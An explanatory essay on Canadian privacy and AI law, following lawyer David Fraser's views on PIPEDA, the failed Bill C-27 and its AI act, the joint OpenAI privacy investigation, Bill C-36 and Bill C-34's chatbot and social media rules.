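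Facebook then asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal, and the Court of Appeal put its own order on hold. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* shows that the court agreed on 12 June 2025 to hear the case, heard it on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment. One of Facebook's lawyers is Barry Sookman, the critic who called AIDA an affront to Parliament. In *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code*, a Canadian Privacy Law Blog post of 26 October 2026, Fraser described the case as still before the court. He found the Commissioner's arguments in the case somewhat awkward beside the new code, under which meaningful consent depends on a young person's capacity to understand.

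The reversal makes the case a weaker warning about the Commissioner's judgment, since three appeal judges agreed with his main conclusions. Therrien can also cite the case as a strong example of delay, because the original complaint dates from 2018 and whether Facebook broke the law is still unsettled more than eight years later. Fraser's preferred model would keep the Federal Court's central role in such disputes and add the power to penalize. That change would not by itself resolve the disputes faster.

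### The AI and Data Commissioner

AIDA's commissioner would have been a civil servant working for the industry minister, whose department also promotes the AI industry. In their 2025 article for McInnes Cooper, Fraser and Sarah Anderson Dykema write that this would have undermined the office's "independence, credibility and authority". They want any future AI commissioner to be an independent officer of Parliament, who reports to Parliament and not to a minister.

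They say this is the Canadian norm and give four examples: the Privacy Commissioner, the Auditor General, the competition commissioner and the human rights commissioner. Only the first two are officers of Parliament. The competition commissioner is appointed by cabinet and heads a bureau in the industry department, but enforces the law independently. The head of the Canadian Human Rights Commission is also a cabinet appointee, although the commission sends its annual reports directly to Parliament and its members have strong protection against dismissal.

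The competition example suggests another solution, in which an official sits within a minister's department but is still credible because the law protects the official's decisions from interference and a separate tribunal rules on contested cases. Fraser had used competition law in this way at the 2023 hearing, but the 2025 article does not call for such a tribunal for AI. An officer of Parliament with all of the minister's powers under AIDA would have been independent of the minister, but would still have both investigated companies and ruled on the results, the combination Fraser objected to in privacy law.

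The article also says that AIDA's model was inconsistent with what is emerging abroad. Europe is a mixed example, because the EU's AI Act requires national regulators to act independently, but the office that supervises general-purpose AI models is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### Automated decisions

The CPPA had its own rules for automated decision systems, separate from AIDA. These systems included software that only assisted a person's judgment. A bank's loan-scoring software, for example, would have counted even if a loan officer used the score to make the final decision.

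The bank would have had to publish a plain-language general account of how it used such systems to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could significantly affect people. If the refused applicant asked for an explanation of the result, the bank would also have had to identify the type of personal information the software used, where it came from and the main factors behind the score, such as a missed payment reported by a credit bureau.

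The applicant would not have gained a right to have someone reconsider the refusal. Quebec's law lets people present their case to an employee who can review the decision, but only for fully automated decisions, so it would not help this applicant. Fraser did not discuss the CPPA's automated-decision rules in his testimony, and his June 2026 post on Bill C-36 does not address the subject.

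## Fraser on existing privacy law, generative AI and what should follow Bill C-27

Fraser told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in 2023 that PIPEDA, the law Bill C-27 would have replaced, "works pretty well as it is". He expected this opinion to sound "somewhat contrarian".

### The case for keeping PIPEDA

Fraser called PIPEDA technologically neutral. Its rules refer to personal information and an organization's purposes for it, not to particular technologies, so a statute from 2001 could cover Facebook, which launched in 2004, and later ChatGPT. He also thought the Privacy Commissioner had not fully used the enforcement powers PIPEDA already provided.

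Fraser liked to say that Bill C-27 "takes PIPEDA and turns it up to 11". He meant that the bill would have kept much the same principles but required companies to do more to justify their decisions and document risks, and exposed them to large penalties.

Liberal MP Tony Van Bynen asked whether Canada would be in a different position if Parliament had passed the bill ten years earlier, and mentioned Facebook and ChatGPT. Fraser wondered whether Van Bynen wanted a world without them. He said he was not sure "the universe would be all that different", because the bill was still based on the ten principles of the Canadian Standards Association code.

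That answer is convincing about the legal standards but less convincing about how companies would have behaved. A company has a stronger reason to follow the same rule when it risks 3% of its worldwide revenue than when it risks bad publicity. Fraser told The Hill Times, for *Data-protection bill needs to be on parliamentary agenda this session* (2021), that people had been "clamouring for significant penalties".

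Therrien named Fraser in disagreeing with him. He said PIPEDA lacked the rules that would ensure protection, and wanted a law that combined principles with rules general enough to still apply as technology changes. When an MP asked which of the current Commissioner's rejected recommendations mattered most, Therrien chose a legal duty to assess privacy risks. He also thought Bill C-27 gave companies too much freedom to define their purposes for using personal information, and wanted it to require explicit and precise purposes.

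Fraser has a point about unused powers. In a primer on PIPEDA published on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog in March 2026, he wrote that the Commissioner can audit companies but, to his knowledge, has never audited a private business. He understood that the office felt it lacked the resources. But the Commissioner can audit a company only with reasonable grounds to believe it is breaking the law, so fuller use of this power would not have given Therrien the audits he wanted, which were free of that condition. He wanted them because customers rarely know how a company uses their data and even the regulator struggles to find out.

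In the primer, Fraser also defends the Commissioner's inability to issue orders or fines, calling it "more of a feature" than a bug. He thinks a court should decide such matters, especially when they depend on the meaning of the statute.

A recent case involving Grok Imagine, an image generator from Elon Musk's xAI, shows the drawback of that arrangement. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the tool launched in July 2025, but its privacy impact assessment was not complete until March 2026. The Commissioner's office recommended that xAI suspend the generator until it could demonstrate safeguards. The companies refused, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. The Commissioner could ask the Federal Court for an order, but that can be slow, as the Facebook case has shown.

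### How PIPEDA applies to a chatbot

Fraser's primer explains PIPEDA in general terms and does not apply it to AI models. As an example of how the rules would work, suppose an American company trains a chatbot on text scraped (copied automatically) from millions of websites. The text includes a newspaper interview with a Halifax teacher, her entry in a professional directory and a forum post in which a former friend describes her illness.

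**Collection.** All three pages contain personal information. Fraser stresses that PIPEDA covers information about an identifiable person even if it is already public. PIPEDA would also apply to the company wherever it was located, if its service had a real and substantial connection to Canada.

The company needs the teacher's consent unless an exception applies. The exception for publicly available information covers only the categories listed in a regulation. The interview probably qualifies, because she gave the information to a newspaper herself. The directory entry qualifies only for uses directly related to the directory's purpose, which don't include training a chatbot. The forum post does not qualify, because someone else wrote it. Fraser says such exceptions "seldom come into play because they're so narrowly tailored".

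The company would therefore have to argue that the teacher had given implied consent. Implied consent depends on how sensitive the information is and what she would reasonably expect, so the argument would be weakest for the post about her illness.

In May 2025 an Alberta court held that the similarly narrow exception for public information in that province's privacy law violated freedom of expression, partly because it would also restrict ordinary search engines. The case concerned Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces to build a search tool for police. Clearview still lost, because the court accepted the provincial commissioner's view that the company's purpose was unreasonable. BLG's *Alberta judgment opens the door to the legitimization of data scraping* (2025) treats the ruling as a significant step towards accepting AI training on public data. The ruling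 does not change PIPEDA, but the federal exception has similar wording and could face the same challenge.

**Purpose.** Even with consent, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It may collect only what those purposes require. A general-purpose chatbot is easier to justify than a tool for identifying strangers, but the chatbot's developer would still have to explain why it needed the forum post. Fraser says that commissioners seldom relied on the appropriate-purpose rule until recently, and that he often disagrees with the Commissioner about which purposes are appropriate.

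A chatbot produces text from statistical patterns, so it could tell a parent that the teacher had lost her job for misconduct even if that appeared nowhere in its training data. PIPEDA requires information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. Fraser writes that this rule "really only comes into play" when an organization uses information to make a decision about someone. On that reading, the rule would clearly apply if a school used the chatbot to screen the teacher for a job, but might not apply to a parent's casual question.

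The teacher could ask what information the company holds about her and have errors corrected. The company would normally have 30 days to respond. It could search its stored training text, but the model consists of numerical values and has no separate file on her. The model may still reproduce passages from its training data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) warns that this is a particular problem when people thought they were posting to a limited audience.

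PIPEDA has no express right to deletion. Fraser derives one from a person's right to withdraw consent and the rule that organizations may keep information only as long as they need it. The company could delete the forum post from its dataset, but a model it had already trained might still reproduce the contents. To prevent that, the company would have to retrain the model or block certain answers.

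### The OpenAI investigation

The Privacy Commissioner's office announced an investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 4 April 2023. The commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the following month. The investigation examined how OpenAI obtained training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. The four offices published their findings on 6 May 2026. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, remarked on the delay in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026), writing that the investigation had begun "Almost three years ago (!)".

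The commissioners accepted that developing and deploying generative AI was an appropriate purpose. But they found OpenAI's use of publicly accessible information "overbroad" and its consent inadequate, according to ITIF's *Canada's Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026). ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, considers the commissioners' approach misguided.

The commissioners also found that ChatGPT had produced false information about people, and that Canadians had trouble accessing, correcting and deleting their data, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*. The finding on false information suggests that they interpret the accuracy rule more broadly than Fraser does.

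The federal findings leave developers a way to comply with PIPEDA. Mondaq's *OpenAI investigation highlights the need for privacy law reform in Canada* explains that a company may be able to rely on implied consent for training data if it is open with the public and reduces the privacy risks, for example by filtering out sensitive information. Part of the reasoning is that people now know more about how companies train AI models, so the developer of an unfamiliar technology probably could not use the same argument. A company that buys data from a supplier would also need contractual assurances about consent and would have to monitor the supplier's compliance.

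In the example of the Halifax teacher, a company could perhaps use the directory entry on this basis but should try to filter out the post about her illness.

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta says in *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) that the initial development of ChatGPT did not comply with federal or provincial law. The joint report recommends improvements and notes that OpenAI has begun to act.

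The investigation gives some support to Fraser's claim that PIPEDA can handle new technology, because regulators applied the law's general rules to large language models and arrived at conditions that a developer might be able to meet. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, also said in a news release that current privacy laws apply to AI, but that updated laws would help. CIPPIC, the public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, is more critical, writing that PIPEDA "was not designed for artificial intelligence".

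The length of the investigation is harder for Fraser to defend. OpenAI had replaced both models long before the findings appeared, and the federal Commissioner could not fine the company for how it had trained them. A new law with larger penalties might not have sped up the investigation, but it would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to deal with these questions before releasing ChatGPT.

Fraser's long June 2026 post on Bill C-36 discusses AI training data but does not mention the OpenAI findings. He also spoke about AI and privacy on a 2026 conference panel with Éloïse Gratton and Brian Kennedy, senior privacy counsel at OpenAI. The published notes are Gratton's *My speaking notes for the IAPP 2026 panel*, which record her views, not his.

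In a later Canadian Privacy Law Blog post about the Commissioner's new children's privacy code, Fraser writes that a regulator's interpretation can be persuasive, but the courts ultimately determine what PIPEDA requires. This also applies to the OpenAI report, so OpenAI or another developer could ask a judge to take a different view if the dispute reached court.

### Europe's alternative to consent

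European law lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the individual's rights do not outweigh that interest. People generally have a right to object to such use. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that developers could use this ground to train AI models, subject to a case-by-case assessment.

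In 2023 Fraser asked the industry committee to align Bill C-27's version more closely with Europe's. He offered to give details, but no member asked for them. Gratton, not Fraser, connected the issue to web data. She told the committee that the bill's exception was narrower than the European one and gave organizations no significant flexibility to collect personal information from the public internet. In her view, this would hold back even legitimate companies whose products needed large amounts of data.

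Therrien accepted the idea of a legitimate-interest exception, provided the law also protected privacy as a fundamental right. But he thought it was good that a photo posted on Facebook remained personal information under Canadian law, and that companies could not treat it as freely available. The two positions are compatible if companies must weigh each use against the interests of the people affected. Closer alignment with Europe would make it easier for developers to train on web data, but would not let them use everything they find.

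### Bill C-36

The government's 2026 plans separate AI from general privacy reform, as Fraser had wanted. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) notes that the new national AI strategy signalled targeted legislation for AI risks. Bill C-36 deals only with private-sector privacy.

Fraser's assessment on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog is similar to his testimony. He writes that the bill takes PIPEDA and "turns the obligations up to eleven". He expects courts and regulators to interpret it more rigidly than PIPEDA, because it rewrites the old code's principles as ordinary statutory language. He also repeats a smaller complaint from 2023 about the name. Both bills called their privacy statute a law about consumers, but Fraser thinks a fundamental right belongs to people as human beings.

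The bill partly meets his request on legitimate interests. It keeps Bill C-27's exception and would require a company to complete a privacy impact assessment before relying on it. The wording Fraser quotes suggests the exception would also cover disclosure to others, which Bill C-27's version did not.

But a company could not use it to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. Fraser asks whether that would rule out search rankings, video recommendations or advertisements. A similar question would arise if an AI developer wanted to use customers' conversations to personalize a chatbot's advice.

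Fraser was surprised that the bill did not expressly allow companies to collect public personal information from the internet to train AI, given how strongly the government supports AI adoption. He did not quite ask for such a rule. Its absence does not amount to a ban, since a developer could still try to rely on the legitimate-interest exception, or on implied consent as the OpenAI findings describe it. An express rule would offer more certainty, but Parliament would have to decide how to treat sensitive information and posts from years before generative AI existed.

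Fraser also criticizes how the bill would treat everyday purchases. It would bar businesses from relying on implied consent when they collect or use information needed to provide something a customer has requested. Fraser imagines a customer tapping a credit card to buy a burger and calls the result "just dumb", because the cashier could not treat the tap as consent. However, another section would let the restaurant collect and use the card details without any consent, as long as a reasonable person would expect it, so the cashier would probably not have to explain anything. Fraser says officials at a technical briefing could not tell him whether the drafting was intentional, so it still needs clarification.

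The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada puts more emphasis on duties that apply while a company is developing a system. Its briefing notes for a 2026 parliamentary study of AI list steps such as determining whether personal data is necessary, assessing the risks and checking regularly whether safeguards work. Fraser agrees that this is good practice, and he told MPs in 2023 that analysing privacy risks was a hallmark of accountability. But he also asked them to exclude AI research and development from AIDA, so he would probably resist an AI law that made such steps compulsory before a product was close to release.

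### Rules for chatbots and social media

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June 2026, contains the government's proposed rules for chatbots. According to Fraser's summary on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog, operators would have to take measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm and from posing as a human or a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. Social media services would have to label AI-generated images, audio and video that people could mistake for real. The maximum penalty would be the higher of $20 million and 5% of worldwide revenue.

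Fraser mostly describes these duties without judging them, but he notes that regulations and a new commission would settle much of the detail. The chatbot rules are much narrower than AIDA. They address particular harms to users and apply to services that people can already use. This fits his 2023 view that the risk begins when AI reaches the public, though he does not make that connection.

He has been much more critical of the bill's ban on social media accounts for people under 16. In 2023 he warned the industry committee that badly designed rules for children could lead to mandatory age verification. Bill C-34 would require social media services to verify or estimate users' ages, and Fraser concludes that everyone with an account would have to undergo an age check.

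In the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34's Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026), Fraser argues that the ban would violate freedom of expression under the Charter. The government would have to show that it limited that freedom no more than reasonably necessary, and he considers a general ban too blunt to pass that test. He cites a ruling of 14 August 2026 in which France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law, but acknowledges that Canada's legal test is different. The Canadian government could also argue that its ban is limited, because young people could still look at social media without an account.

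Fraser has also raised a concern about the privacy of chatbot conversations. In *Lawful Access is back* (2026), he writes that Bill C-22, which covers police and intelligence access to data, would probably require AI chatbot providers to build in a way for the authorities to connect to their systems. Unlike Bill C-34's chatbot rules, which cover how the software treats its users, this requirement would affect who else could see what users tell a chatbot.
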